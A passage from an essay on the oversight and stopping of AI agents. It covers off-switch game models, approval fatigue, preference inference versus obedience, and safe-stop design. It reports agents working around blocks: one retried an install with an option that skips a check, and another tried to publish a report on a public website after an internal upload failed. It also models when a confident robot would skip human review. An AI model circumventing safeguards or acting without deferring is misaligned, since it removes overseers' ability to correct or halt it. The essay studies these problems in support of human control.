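There is little evidence about how well any such stop works. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) notes that laws and international commitments call for ways to halt AI systems while they run, although the assumption that these methods work remains untested. An agent may also have started other agents, and the legal scholar Noam Kolt, cited in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), warns that stopping it may mean stopping each of these sub-agents too.

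### Misread orders and ways around a refusal

A spacecraft either accepts or rejects a command, but an AI agent has to interpret its instructions, so an order can go wrong even if the person worded it as intended. Anthropic gives examples adapted from its own records. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program), and the agent began deleting those on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to someone else.

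Readback can help with AI agents if the agent reports its interpretation of a command rather than repeating the words. If a user says "clean up old branches" and the agent replies "I will delete these 14 branches from the shared server," the user can catch a misunderstanding. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

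When a spacecraft rejects a command, nothing happens, but a blocked AI agent may look for another way to reach its goal. When a check stopped one agent from installing new software, it tried again with an option that skips the check. Another agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public website. Auto mode tells a blocked agent to find a safer method and not to work around the block, but the agent has to interpret that instruction too. Operators can test a fixed command sequence in advance, but they can't test every route an agent might take, because it may choose a different one next time.

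Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed 547 safety failures by programming agents among 16,586 reported issues, according to a summary in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026). They rated 326 as high or critical, and over 65% occurred during ordinary work, while agents were fixing bugs or setting up software. Like JPL's incident reports, these figures count problems and can't be used alone to calculate an error rate.

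Agents' actions also affect people, and a rollback cannot undo all of those effects. It cannot make a customer forget a message, and it cannot reverse the copying of private data that occurred in the 2026 test incidents.

### When a machine should question an order

An agent that has to interpret its orders might also judge whether they are good. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, analyses the closely related question of when a machine should let a person switch it off. In its model, a robot is considering an action but does not know whether its owner would want it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and let the owner decide.

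Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives switching off a value of zero. The average value of acting at once is:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

A person who always knows which case applies would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, the robot loses some of the good actions and carries out some of the bad ones:

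0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Deferring is better than acting as long as 6 − 10e is greater than 2, so e must be below 0.4. More generally, if the robot is at least 50% confident that the action is good, it should defer whenever the person is less likely to be wrong than it is:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Deferring is better if the person errs less than |
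|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 1% |

The robot therefore has a reason to accept the off switch only while it is unsure of its own judgment. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion with a different model. A robot facing a perfectly rational person never disables the switch, but if the person can err, the switch is safe only if the robot is uncertain.

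The game also shows how much approval fatigue reduces the value of deferring to people. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands, and users refuse about 3% of all requests. If people wrongly approve and wrongly refuse at those rates, deferring to them is worth 0.6 × 10 × 0.97 − 0.4 × 10 × 0.864, or about 2.4, barely more than the 2 that the robot gets without asking.

A robot may be overconfident. Suppose it estimates a 95% probability that an action is good when the true figure is 60%, and the person overseeing it errs 10% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9 and deferring 8.5, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth only 2 and deferring 5, so the robot has skipped a check it needed.

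In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli and colleagues showed that when people sometimes give orders that go against their own preferences, a robot that works out what they want can do better than one that follows every order literally. They also found that the advantage can disappear if the robot has a wrong model of what people care about, and suggested that robots should err on the side of obedience.

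A small example shows both effects. A person prefers either A or B, and each order matches the true preference 90% of the time. After three orders for A and then one for B, the odds are 81 to 1 that the person prefers A. An obedient robot would do B, while a robot that infers preferences would do A and nearly always be right. But if the person gave the fourth order because circumstances had changed, the second robot would still treat it as a mistake and do A.

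The main objection to letting machines question orders is that a machine that discounts unusual orders will also discount corrections, which usually contradict earlier instructions. The more certain it is of its mistaken view, the more readily it will do so. Asking is safer than refusing. An agent that thinks an order is a mistake can explain why and wait, then obey if the person repeats the order. This requires one exchange of messages, which takes seconds on a computer and about forty minutes when Mars is as far away as it was during the Perseverance drives.

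### Exempting the stop command

One reply to the objection is to let a machine question any order except an order to stop, much as a robotaxi could check before obeying a command to go. A machine with a mistaken belief could then argue about its work but could not keep people from stopping it. People should also be able to stop the machine from outside, by cutting off its access or power, so that stopping it does not depend on its agreement.

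The reply depends on stopping being harmless, as it is in the off-switch game, where switching off is worth zero. But an agent that stops halfway through moving records between two databases may leave some in both and some in neither. If it stops after paying a supplier but before recording the payment, someone may pay again. Suppose stopping is worth −5 instead of zero. Deferring is then worth 4 − 11e, where e is the person's error rate, and it beats acting at once only if e is below 18%, down from 40%. If stopping is worth −10, the same as the bad outcome, deferring to even a perfect supervisor is no better than acting at once.

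The law professor Oren Perez discusses how stopping a system can do harm in *The Law of Stop* (2026). Pressing an escalator's red stop button without cause can injure riders, and a chemical plant has to shut down in a set order. The European Union's AI Act requires that people can bring high-risk systems to a "halt in a safe state", but Perez finds that such rules rarely define a safe state. Of 40 laws and other instruments he examined, seven contained binding requirements on stopping, and none fully covered how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may start again.

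Perez also gives a reason not to make stopping harder. He had two language models code about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI, and they coded roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept as cases where nobody had stopped the system. Incident collections leave out systems that people stopped before they did harm, so the true share is probably lower. Even so, failing to stop a system seems to be a much more common problem than stopping one without good reason.

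Designers can keep the exemption and make stopping less disruptive. An agent that works in transactions can stop at any point before the commit without leaving any changes behind. For other work, industrial machinery offers a model. The safety standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes cutting the power immediately from a controlled stop, in which the machine keeps its power until it has come to rest. An agent could likewise have a minute to finish or reverse its current step before outside software removes its access. Without a time limit, the agent would decide for itself when it had finished and could put off stopping indefinitely. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests narrowing the agent's authority where a full stop would cause serious losses.

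The exemption should cover only orders to the agent to stop its own work. An order to switch off something else is an ordinary command and can be wrong. SOHO's operators switched off a working gyro, and the pilot at Nogales unintentionally cut off his aircraft's fuel. An agent that runs a hospital's computers should stop at once when its operator tells it to, but if the operator tells it to shut down the backup power supply, it should first ask the operator to confirm.
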